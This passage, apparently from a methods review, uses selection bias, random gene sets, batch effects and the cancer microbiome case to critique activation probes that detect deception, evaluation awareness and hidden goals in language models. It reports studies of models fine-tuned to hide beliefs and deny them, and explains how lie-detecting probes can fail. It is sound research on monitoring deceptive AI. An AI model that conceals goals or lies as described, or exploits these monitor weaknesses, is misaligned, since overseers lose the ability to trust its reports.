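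McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, applied both corrections to the breast cancer data behind the 70-gene signature, using 78 patients, 5,422 genes and 14 sizes of gene list. With eight genes, the error was 15% when they selected the genes once on all the patients, and 29% when they repeated the selection in each round of cross-validation. But eight was one of the sizes that had tied for the lowest error, and adding a second layer of cross-validation to allow for that choice raised the error to 37%. Predicting that every patient would stay free of the disease would have been wrong 44% of the time, so most of the apparent advantage over that prediction had come from selection.

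They also point out that nobody can make these corrections with data on only the selected genes. The same would apply to a probe paper that released activations from only its best layer.

Researchers can also try entirely different methods. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) tested 124 variants of ten common types of classifier, varying the number of genes, how they were chosen and other settings. They ran every variant on the colon data and on a prostate cancer dataset of 102 samples and 5,908 genes. They shuffled the labels 20 times, which removes any real signal but keeps the correlations between genes.

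The best variant typically had an error of 31% on the shuffled colon data and 41% on the shuffled prostate data, while always predicting the more common class would give errors of about 35% and 49%. Every variant used correct cross-validation, so the bias came entirely from reporting the best of them. Much of it came from choosing among the ten types of classifier, and fine-tuning each type added only a moderate amount.

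With the real labels, cutting the number of samples hardly changed the lowest error estimate. For colon cancer, it stayed at 12% to 13% even with 60% of the original data. Each classifier got worse with less data, but the error estimates also became noisier, so the lowest one fell further below the true error by chance. The best result from a small dataset may therefore be poor evidence of how well any of the methods works.

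Boulesteix and Strobl recommend a separate validation set when there are at least about 150 samples. For smaller studies, they suggest reporting the best error alongside the best error on shuffled labels. For colon cancer, researchers would report that gene expression reduced the lowest achievable error from 31% with shuffled labels to 11% with the real ones. This comparison accounts for the number of methods tried without requiring an estimate of how similar they are. Boulesteix and Strobl are less sure about using nested cross-validation to choose between types of classifier, because it takes a lot of computation and the result is hard to interpret when each round may pick a different type.

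### How many probes a researcher can choose from

Probe researchers make many choices, although most don't select individual coordinates. They can train a probe on any of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. They can use the activations at the last token of the prompt, the last token of the response or some point in between, or take the average or maximum across tokens. They also choose how strongly to penalize large weights. For deception probes, they choose the wording of the instructions that make the model produce honest and dishonest training examples. With 80 layers, three token positions, five penalty strengths and ten wordings, there are 12,000 possible probes.

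Even choosing the layer alone can create an impressive result from nothing. Suppose the test set has ten positives and ten negatives, and a probe's scores have no relation to the labels. Its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of

√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋) ) = √(21/1,200) ≈ 0.13

where n₊ and n₋ are now the numbers of positive and negative test examples. For a balanced test set, this is close to the approximation in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which is 1 divided by the square root of three times the total number of test examples. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean. The best of 80 useless probes therefore has an average AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.132, or 0.82.

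| Test examples per class | Standard error of a useless probe's AUROC | Average best of 10 probes | Average best of 80 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Each layer adds to the output of the layer before it, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the errors in every pair of AUROCs had the same correlation ρ, the best probe's average excess over 0.5 would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten examples per class, the best of 80 probes would average 0.73 if ρ were 0.5 and 0.60 if it were 0.9. In real models the correlation varies, because distant layers have less in common than neighbouring ones.

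A researcher can measure the inflation directly using Boulesteix and Strobl's method of shuffling the labels, retraining the probes for every layer and recording the best score. This takes little compute for linear probes, because the language model has to process the text only once.

Comparing layers is still reasonable. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends it because the best depth differs between models, and reports gains of up to 0.06 in AUROC. With 20 test examples, though, the standard error is twice the largest of those gains, so which layer scores highest would mostly depend on chance. With 1,000 examples per class, it would mostly depend on real differences between layers. The paper also found that an AUROC from pooled cross-validation results was about 1.4 times as noisy as one from a single held-out set, so chance has more influence on comparisons that use it.

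The closest counterpart to gene selection is choosing features for probes built on sparse autoencoders, which can have from 16,000 to a million features. If the features were independent random numbers, each would have about a one in 92,000 chance of perfectly separating ten positives from ten negatives, counting separation in either direction. An autoencoder with 131,000 features would then contain one or two perfect separators on average, and one with a million would contain about 11. The real numbers would be lower because most of these features are zero on most inputs. But a researcher who ranked the features on all 20 examples and then cross-validated the best ones would repeat the geneticists' error almost exactly.

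### How probe papers make their choices

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B can tell a test from real use. They trained a probe on each of 80 layers with each of six datasets, making 480 probes. They used one benchmark both to pick the layer with the highest AUROC for each dataset and to set the alarm threshold. Their headline results, AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, come from the same benchmark, so they must be somewhat too high.

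Nguyen and colleagues compared one probe, which scored 0.816, with random probes on the same layer, which scored 0.517. The trained probe was the best of 80, so a fairer comparison would have used the best layer for the random probes too. Still, selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if the benchmark had only 100 examples of each kind, the best of 80 useless probes would score about 0.60 on average. They also tried the six chosen probes on other datasets without changing the threshold. One probe was highly accurate on several datasets, and the others were less consistent.

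Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, searched more widely but held out some data. They studied Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. They tried ten wordings of the training instructions on every layer, because earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues had traced most of a probe's performance to those instructions. They picked the combination of wording and layer that did best on three evaluation datasets, and an appendix gives its scores on those same datasets.

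For the larger of two Qwen3 models, the chosen probe's AUROC was 0.791 on role-playing, 0.606 on a benchmark of common misconceptions and 0.553 on the model's answers to ten sensitive questions. The selection makes all three scores optimistic, so 0.553 is weak evidence that the probe worked on the sensitive questions at all. But those ten questions were a development set. The researchers had set aside 90 others for testing, which played no part in choosing the probe, so the search should not have inflated the probe's results in the final comparison of lie-detection methods. In that comparison, the probe did worse on the larger model than asking the model whether its answer was accurate, and about as well on the smaller one.

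Other papers separate the steps completely. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that use software tools, trained a probe for each layer on one set of data and picked the layer on a second, without using the final test results for either step. The second set had 2,560 responses per model, from 16 scenarios in 11 families. For one model, Qwen, only two of these responses were unsafe, and both came from the same scenario family. When *PRISM* estimated the uncertainty by resampling families, about 35% of the resamples contained only safe or only unsafe responses. Keeping the test data separate protects the final estimate from bias, but it doesn't ensure that there is enough information to choose a good layer.

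In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted the representation of one of nine sentences into a model's activations and trained a probe to identify the sentence. When they cross-validated the probe, they kept all trials that used the same passage of text together, so the probe was never tested on a passage used in its training. They chose the layer and strength of the insertion using the finished model's own accuracy at naming the sentence instead of the probe's score. The same layer and strength did best in all three folds of a cross-validation. They used these settings for every earlier stage of the model's training, so no stage could look better because its settings had been chosen to suit it.

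When researchers can't easily choose a setting in advance, they can report every result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes at many token positions on four benchmarks. The best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661, at a position just before the model began reasoning, and its confidence interval included chance on two of the benchmarks. Another probe reached 0.931 at that position on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485 across all four. A paper that reported only that benchmark would have presented an excellent but misleading result.

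Similarly, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) planned to read the last token of each prompt in six models. This worked for five, but for the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe was close to chance in all but the first few layers. For that model alone, the paper added a version that averaged over all the tokens. Because the paper disclosed this change, readers can treat that result with more caution than the other five.

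### Comparing methods when each has many variants

Selection can also distort a comparison between two methods, because the one with more variants has more chances to score well by luck. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed their tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to avoid this. They compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, using mainly Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they ranked the autoencoder features by how much each differed between the two classes, using only the training data, and kept the top 16 or 128. They chose each method's settings by its AUROC on validation data.

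Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation AUROC from a collection and measures only that one on the test set. They ran this procedure with and without the autoencoder probes in the collection. If the autoencoder probes were useful, adding them should have raised the test score. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The autoencoder probes didn't help with scarce or imbalanced data either. The researchers warn that if they had instead built probes from many autoencoders and picked the best by test score, they might have concluded that autoencoders were better.

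One step did use test scores. The researchers narrowed down the many available autoencoders by comparing their average test AUROC across all the tasks. This could only have favoured the autoencoder probes, which lost anyway, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion. Choosing by an average over 113 tasks also leaves much less room for luck than choosing separately for each task.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a case where giving one kind of probe more options changed the result. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when they instead took each feature's maximum over all the tokens, while the ordinary probes still read only the last one. Once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to pool tokens too, and used validation data to choose when each kind should pool, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell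 to 8.7%. In their guidelines for genomics, Dupuy and Simon had similarly asked researchers to report the results of every algorithm they tried, not only the most accurate.

### Whether anyone has audited probe papers

Nobody appears to have audited probe papers as Dupuy and Simon audited microarray studies, so we don't know how common selection bias is among them. The examples above range from choosing settings and reporting results on the same benchmark to using fully separate data for each, but they are too few and were not chosen systematically enough to estimate a rate.

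The closest work, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), re-tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on a new dataset of 8,916 responses from three models. Many of the probes failed to recognize falsehoods when a model was playing a character who believed them. The new dataset could not have influenced the original choices of layer or wording. But it also differed in content from the probes' training data, so we can't tell from these failures how much of the earlier accuracy was due to selection. Measuring that would require fresh examples of the same kind as the original test data, which probe researchers can often generate.

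## Results that random genes and random networks also produce

A researcher can keep the test data separate from the training data, find that a classifier clearly beats chance, and still learn little from the result. Chance is the right comparison only if a classifier built from irrelevant measurements would do no better than guessing. In breast cancer, randomly chosen sets of genes often predict survival better than chance. Probes can also find information about a text in language models whose weights are random.

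### Signatures with no connection to cancer

Many cancer studies have used signatures to argue that a biological process drives the disease. The researchers studied the process in cells or animals, found genes whose expression changed with it, and showed that the expression of those genes in tumours was related to how long patients lived. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested the last step with three signatures that should have had nothing to do with breast cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat" by other mice, and one from skin cells taken from different parts of the body.

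They used data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each signature, they combined the expression of its genes into a single score, the first principal component, and compared the survival of patients above and below the median score. The difference in survival was significant for all three signatures.

They then tried 1,890 gene sets from a public database covering all of biomedical research, and 67% were significantly related to survival at the 5% level. Because the database might have contained an unusual number of cancer genes, they replaced each set with the same number of random genes, and the share rose to 77%.

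Finally, they compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. By the usual test against chance, 42 of the 47 were significantly related to survival. But 28 beat fewer than 95% of the random sets, and 11 of those did worse than the median random set. Large random sets were especially likely to pass the usual test. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes were significant, as were all 1,000 of the sets with 1,345 genes.

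### A signal shared by half the genes

Venet and colleagues traced most of this to proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, which doctors had used for decades to judge how dangerous a breast tumour is. Dividing cells change the expression of thousands of genes. To measure proliferation, the researchers started with PCNA, a gene whose protein helps cells copy their DNA. They found the 131 genes whose expression followed PCNA most closely across 36 normal tissues, and used the median expression of these genes as an index. In the 295 tumours, 58% of the genes measured correlated significantly with the index.

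A simple model shows why large random sets do so well. Suppose each gene has a correlation of *r* with proliferation and otherwise varies independently. The average of *k* genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

If each gene's correlation with proliferation (*r*) is 0.2, a single gene is a poor measure of proliferation, but the average of ten genes has a correlation of 0.54 and the average of 100 has a correlation of 0.90. Genes that become less active as cells divide can contribute too, because a principal component can give them negative weights.

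To remove the effect of proliferation, the researchers predicted each gene's expression from the index and kept only the difference between the predicted and measured values. Most of the relationship between the signatures and survival disappeared, although a few signatures still predicted survival strongly. To check that the adjustment had not damaged the data, the researchers repeated it after shuffling the index values among the patients. The signatures then predicted survival as well as they had in the unadjusted data.

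Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't remove its correlation with proliferation. When Venet and colleagues did this with a stem-cell signature, the remaining genes were still much more correlated with proliferation than genes in general. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found a similar pattern in a larger collection of data, where 71% of the 524 genes related to survival were strongly co-expressed with proliferation.

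### Objections to the random-gene result

A signature can be useful to doctors even if random genes predict nearly as well. Venet and colleagues stress that their result concerns what a signature reveals about biology, not its usefulness in the clinic. *Robust prognostic value of a knowledge-based proliferation signature* supports this distinction with a signature of 110 genes chosen for their link to proliferation. The signature predicted survival in five datasets with more than 1,000 breast, kidney and lung cancer patients, and it mostly picked out the same patients as several well-known signatures. Those well-known signatures may have been measuring proliferation, but they still identified patients at higher risk.

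In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) disputed the result itself. They noted that the three unrelated signatures had only modest effects, with the death rate in one group about 1.8 to 2.4 times that in the other. Venet and colleagues had also counted a relationship in either direction as a success, whereas researchers using a real signature specify in advance whether a high score is bad. Their main argument was that a random signature that works in one group of patients should fail in others. They found that the mouse signature predicted almost nothing in other patients, with ratios of death or relapse rates of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1.

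This retest is weaker than it looks because all of the patients had HER2-positive breast cancer. Proliferation predicts outcome mostly in tumours with the oestrogen receptor, which many HER2-positive tumours lack. A signature that measures proliferation could therefore fail in these patients and still work in a group as mixed as the original 295.

Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main comparisons on a second cohort of almost 400 patients. Associations with survival were weaker there, but about half of the database's gene sets were still significantly associated with it, and only about 30% of the published signatures beat 95% of random sets. Liu and colleagues accept the test in principle and recommend that fewer than 5% of 1,000 random signatures match a new one. Their own 17-gene signature passed, ranking second, twelfth and second in three comparisons.

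How often random gene sets predict survival depends on the dataset. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, tested 5,000 random sets of 64 genes on each of 34 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. Significantly more than 5% of the random sets predicted survival in 17 datasets, and significantly fewer did in seven. The share for breast cancer was only 21%. Because the share varies between datasets, researchers cannot use a baseline measured in a different group of patients.

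Shimoni also split the datasets in half to see whether the same random gene sets worked in both halves. For bladder cancer, an average of 28% of the sets were significant in each half, and 12% were significant in both, compared with the roughly 8% expected if the two results were unrelated. The results for random sets do repeat to some extent, but repeating them within one dataset is easier than repeating them in patients from another hospital.

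Adjusting for proliferation removed the excess in only two of the 17 datasets. Shimoni suggests that mixtures of cancer subtypes are often responsible. When the data combined glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, with slower-growing brain tumours, 99% of random gene sets predicted survival. For glioblastoma alone, only 7% did. The two types differ in many genes and in how long patients live, so almost any set of genes can tell them apart. A probe dataset that combines two very different kinds of text might have the same problem.

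### Control tasks

Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced a similar problem before probes were widely used in AI safety. A probe might label "dog" as a noun because it has learned to recognize that word, even if the model contains no general representation of nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech from a list of 45 and using that label wherever the word appeared. These labels were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorizing words.

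Hewitt and Liang's control task gives a word the same random label in every sentence, unlike shuffling the labels of individual examples. A probe that has memorized the words can therefore do well on sentences it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

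| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing words. Reducing the network to ten hidden units made memorization harder and barely affected its accuracy on the real labels.

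Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine information across words had random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this version and 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model, so accuracy alone barely distinguished the two. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognizing words.

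Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that the ideal solution is a lookup table, which returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. In real grammar, by contrast, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Accuracy therefore depends on how easily words can be identified from the model's representations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize them.

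Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, but these tasks are hard to adapt to deception, where the label belongs to a whole response and responses rarely repeat. The closest equivalent might be to give each scenario a random label and apply it to every response in that scenario. This would measure how well a probe can recognize scenarios, but it would only be informative if the same scenarios appeared in training and testing. Researchers can keep a probe from relying on scenario recognition by testing it on new scenarios.

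### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of places tested. In place of the salmon, the paper used BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights set at random, and had it process 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews.

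In the paper, researchers averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and looked for principal components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several passed the 5% significance threshold. As in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expected a standard correction to remove these correlations. A simple probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing in cross-validation.

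A random network can still contain information about sentiment because it assigns each word its own vector. The average activation therefore depends on which words the sentence contains, so a probe can learn to classify reviews by detecting words such as "awful", which usually appears in negative ones.

To find out whether a trained network does better than this, the paper proposes the following test:

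1. Train the probe on the real network and record its test accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, retrain the probe in the same way and record its accuracy again.
3. Repeat step 2 for B random networks, and count how many of them match or beat the real one.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100, it is about 0.01.

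The paper applied the test to three tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences and the normal, trained BERT. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, the probe did significantly better than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

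The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small research model. This time the randomized model kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Much of the geographical information was therefore already in the word vectors, but the trained layers made some of it easier to read.

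A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. BERT may represent sentiment in a way that adds little to what a probe can already get from the words. As the paper says of parts of speech, the important measure is how much the trained model adds to the random one.

That gain can be large. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in untrained copies of them. The areas under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and from 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained ones. Depending on the model, a third to a half of the improvement over chance (0.5) was therefore present without training. The paper used only one set of random weights per model, so it can't show how much the untrained scores vary.

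### What each comparison tests

A null model is a comparison known to lack the effect in question. The table lists four that researchers can use with probes. The appropriate one depends on what they want to claim.

| Null model | What a better result from the real probe shows | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels | The model represents the state |
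| Random directions | The probe's direction separates the classes better than an arbitrary one | The model represents the state |
| Random weights | Training made the information easier to read | The model represents the state, beyond the words it was given |
| Text-only classifier | The probe provides something that the classifier could not get from the text | The monitor is worth adding to one that reads text, or the probe reveals something hidden |

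Rerunning the procedure with shuffled labels is a good way to expose errors in it, such as choosing the best of 80 layers by test score. But a probe that has only learned to recognize the word "awful" would still score higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, because "awful" is related to the true labels.

Random directions are much easier to beat than random genes, although they look like the closest match. Suppose the centres of two classes are six standard deviations apart in an activation with 8,192 independent coordinates. The best direction would classify 99.9% of examples correctly. Along a typical random direction, the centres are only about 6/√8,192, or 0.07, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52. Nguyen and colleagues therefore learned little about how widely the signal was spread when they found that random probes scored 0.517 in their study of evaluation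 awareness. A closer match to the random-gene test would be to pick random subsets of coordinates and use the first principal component of each as a score.

Comparing a probe on the trained model with one on a network with random weights tests whether the trained model contributes anything beyond a scrambled copy of its input. A company that only wants an alarm may not need its probe to pass this test. A probe that catches 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks can be useful even if it relies on certain words appearing in them. Proliferation signatures are useful to doctors for the same reason. The company still needs to know whether a cheaper method of reading the text would work as well, and how the probe performs on realistic cases.

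Beating a null model does not show how many cases of dishonesty a probe misses, so none of these comparisons can establish that a model is honest when the probe flags nothing.

### When the output is supposed to hide the answer

The text-only baseline matters most when researchers claim that a probe reveals something that can't be learned from the model's output. If another system could reach the same classification by reading the output, that claim is wrong. The baseline also has to be strong, because a probe can outperform a poor text classifier even when the information is in the text.

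Nguyen and colleagues compared their probes with simple rules based on prompt length and special tokens, which would catch only the most obvious cues. *Caught in the Act* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge whether arguments were deceptive. These models may understand the arguments well, but unlike the probe, they were not trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. A text classifier trained on those examples would be better at exposing cues peculiar to the dataset.

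The text given to the classifier also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors on AI agents, but did not give the monitors the agent's system prompt or its reasoning. The agent's activations can carry information from the system prompt, so the probes may have had an advantage. The comparison is reasonable for an operator choosing between the two monitors, but it cannot show that the activations contained information missing from the full text.

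In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to have a hidden belief or behaviour, such as believing that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They checked that the belief or behaviour was there using the models' written reasoning, which revealed it. The detectors were two kinds of probe and a classifier that used the probabilities the model assigned to yes-or-no answers. On lies that a prompt had encouraged the original models to tell, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy, which weights lies and honest answers equally, of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

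One possible explanation is that the detectors had relied on visible signs of prompted lying, such as instructions to play a role. Another is that models fine-tuned to lie represent lies differently. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues note that it did so partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results in the same kind of test. They trained probes on a larger and more varied collection of falsehoods, and used seven models from Cooney and colleagues' work and one of their own. For each model, they compared false denials of its own hidden goal with true denials of goals it didn't have. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models.

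These denials came from the same model but referred to different goals, so their text was not identical. In the experiment with two models that denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully, the text was the same but the models differed. The probe did well in both experiments, which makes it less likely that it was reacting only to the wording or to some general difference between the models.

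The models' written denials concealed their goals, but the researchers may not have needed a probe to find the hidden information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which answer it would have written. This score had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

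## Confounders that track the label

A classifier can outperform controls that use shuffled labels, random genes or random networks and still rely on the wrong difference between two groups. If a laboratory measures its cancer samples on Monday and its healthy samples on Tuesday, a classifier can score well by recognizing the day. The day is a confounder, a variable that varies with the label and lets a classifier succeed without detecting the intended property. Testing on separate samples doesn't expose the problem, because the laboratory measured them on the same schedule.

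### How a batch effect produces an accurate classifier

A batch effect is a difference between measurements that comes from when, where or how a laboratory made them. A new type of chip or an adjustment to a machine can shift thousands of measurements at once, each by too little to notice. Suppose 100 independent measurements are all half a standard deviation higher on Tuesday than on Monday. The centres of the two days' samples are then 0.5 × √100 = 5 standard deviations apart, so the best linear classifier can identify the day from a single sample 99.4% of the time.

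If each day has the same mix of patients, knowing the day does not help to predict the diagnosis, and the batch effect only adds noise. But suppose the laboratory has 100 cancer samples and 100 healthy ones, and runs 90 of the cancer samples and 10 of the healthy ones on Monday, and the rest on Tuesday. A classifier that uses only the day is right for 180 of the 200 samples, or 90%. After a random split, the day still matches the diagnosis for about 90% of the samples in each half, so the classifier also appears to work on the test samples. With 2,000 samples on the same schedule, the researchers would only measure the 90% more precisely. Shuffling the labels would not expose the problem either, because the day really is related to the diagnosis in these data.

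*Biasogram*, a paper on visualizing technical bias, describes a 2007 gene expression study that used 83 ovarian tumours to build a predictor of response to chemotherapy. Critics pointed out several flaws, including that response varied with the date the laboratory ran the samples. The article was retracted in 2012, although the critics had not established how much of the predictor's performance came from the dates.

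### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when few patients survive five years, but surgery alone cures most patients with stage I cancer. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, described a blood test that seemed to detect the disease at every stage. They put serum, the liquid part of blood, on a coated chip, released its proteins with a laser and timed their flight down a tube. Among proteins with the same charge, heavier ones fly more slowly, so the flight time gives each protein's mass-to-charge ratio. Each sample produced about 15,200 readings of signal strength, one at each ratio.

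A search program tried sets of five to 20 readings and kept the sets that best separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without. It recombined those sets until it found five readings that separated the two groups completely. The researchers then tested this pattern on 116 new samples without telling the operators the diagnoses. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and classified 63 of the other 66 samples as not cancer.

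This study avoided the mistakes that Dupuy and Simon found in many microarray papers. It had a separate, reasonably large test set that was not used to choose the readings. According to the paper, the laboratory also ran cancer and control samples at the same time, mixed together on the same chips.

Petricoin and colleagues posted their data online and later added two more datasets. The first addition came from running the same blood samples on a different type of chip. The second addition used the same type of chip as the first, but with new samples, 162 from women with cancer and 91 from healthy women. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) examined all three datasets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*.

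In the first dataset, the test put 16 samples from women with benign diseases in neither the cancer group nor the healthy group, and these counted as correct "not cancer" results. Baggerly and colleagues found that these 16 looked very different from all the other samples in that dataset but closely resembled those in the second dataset, where the same women's samples did not stand out. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure partway through the first experiment. About a quarter of the test's 63 correct "not cancer" results may therefore have come from detecting that change.

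The third dataset had a more serious problem. Readings at just two ratios, 2.79 and 245.2, separated every cancer sample from every healthy one. A ratio of 2.79 is too low for any protein fragment, and readings at such low ratios are mostly noise from a chemical that helps the sample absorb the laser's energy. If the noise differs between the two groups, the laboratory probably handled them differently, which likely affected the readings at other ratios too.

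The original team replied that it had mixed the samples at random and that the signal might be biology nobody yet understood. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, pointed out that the team's website now described the third dataset as not randomized. Another group had seemed to confirm the signal independently, by choosing 18 readings using the second dataset and finding that they perfectly separated cancer patients from healthy women in the third. But Baggerly and colleagues separated the third dataset almost perfectly with 18 readings picked at random. Also, 13 of the other group's 18 readings were higher in cancer patients in one dataset and higher in healthy women in the other, which should not happen with a real marker of cancer.

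In a later experiment with a more precise machine, the laboratory ran all the control samples before any of the cancer samples, and a breakdown mostly affected the later samples. The original team replied that it had planned this order, but the order still makes it impossible to separate the effect of cancer from the effect of time.

The evidence against the original 2002 result is weaker. Baggerly and colleagues could not reproduce its separation of cancer from healthy samples, but only because the posted data had gone through a background correction that nobody can reverse. The clear fault in that dataset concerns the benign samples. Age may also have been a confounder, since the median age in the test set was 59 for the women with cancer and 48 for the healthy women. Petricoin and colleagues judged that the ages were not substantially different, but a pattern that partly tracked age would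 have had an advantage in both the training and test samples.

### A cancer signal in columns of zeros

Researchers can also introduce a confounder while trying to remove one. Poore, Knight and colleagues searched The Cancer Genome Atlas for microbial genetic material in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Nature, 2020). They reported that nearly all of the atlas's 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes, and that most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. The work was central to the founding of the company Micronoma.

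Some of the microbes made little sense. The most important one for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was a shrimp virus called Hepandensovirus. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two errors.

One error inflated the counts of microbial DNA. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, and Poore and colleagues compared the fragments that had not matched the human genome with a database of microbial genomes. Matching is imperfect, so in the three cancer types Gihawi and colleagues checked, an average of more than a million human fragments remained in each sample. Some of these were counted as bacterial because many unfinished bacterial genomes in the database mistakenly included stretches of human DNA, and the database had no human genome. Poore and colleagues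 counted 327,985 Streptococcus fragments in one bladder tumour, but Gihawi and colleagues found only one when they used a database that contained complete bacterial genomes and the human genome. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later recounted 5,734 samples and found that most of the earlier counts were greatly inflated, often more than a thousandfold.

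The other error explains how a classifier could identify a cancer using a virus that was not in the samples. The samples came from several sequencing centres with different equipment, so Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts with a procedure called Voom-SNM, which puts them on a logarithmic scale and then tries to remove technical differences. The raw count for the shrimp virus was zero in all 79 adrenocortical samples and in all but one of the other samples in the collection of 17,625. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore find 90% of these cancers by checking for that value.

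To test how well classifiers could do with such values, Gihawi and colleagues picked out samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish one tumour from another. They then filled in the adjusted values for 66 of these microbes in 12,803 tumours and ran the original classification code. Across 32 cancer types, the classifiers correctly identified a median of 94% of the tumours of the target type and rejected 90% of the others. For 14 types, they did at least as well as the published classifiers.

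### How the adjustment might have marked the samples

Gihawi and colleagues did not know which step of the adjustment had gone wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to the uneven spread of cancer types across centres. Ten types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from a centre at the University of North Carolina, while the Washington University centre contributed only four.

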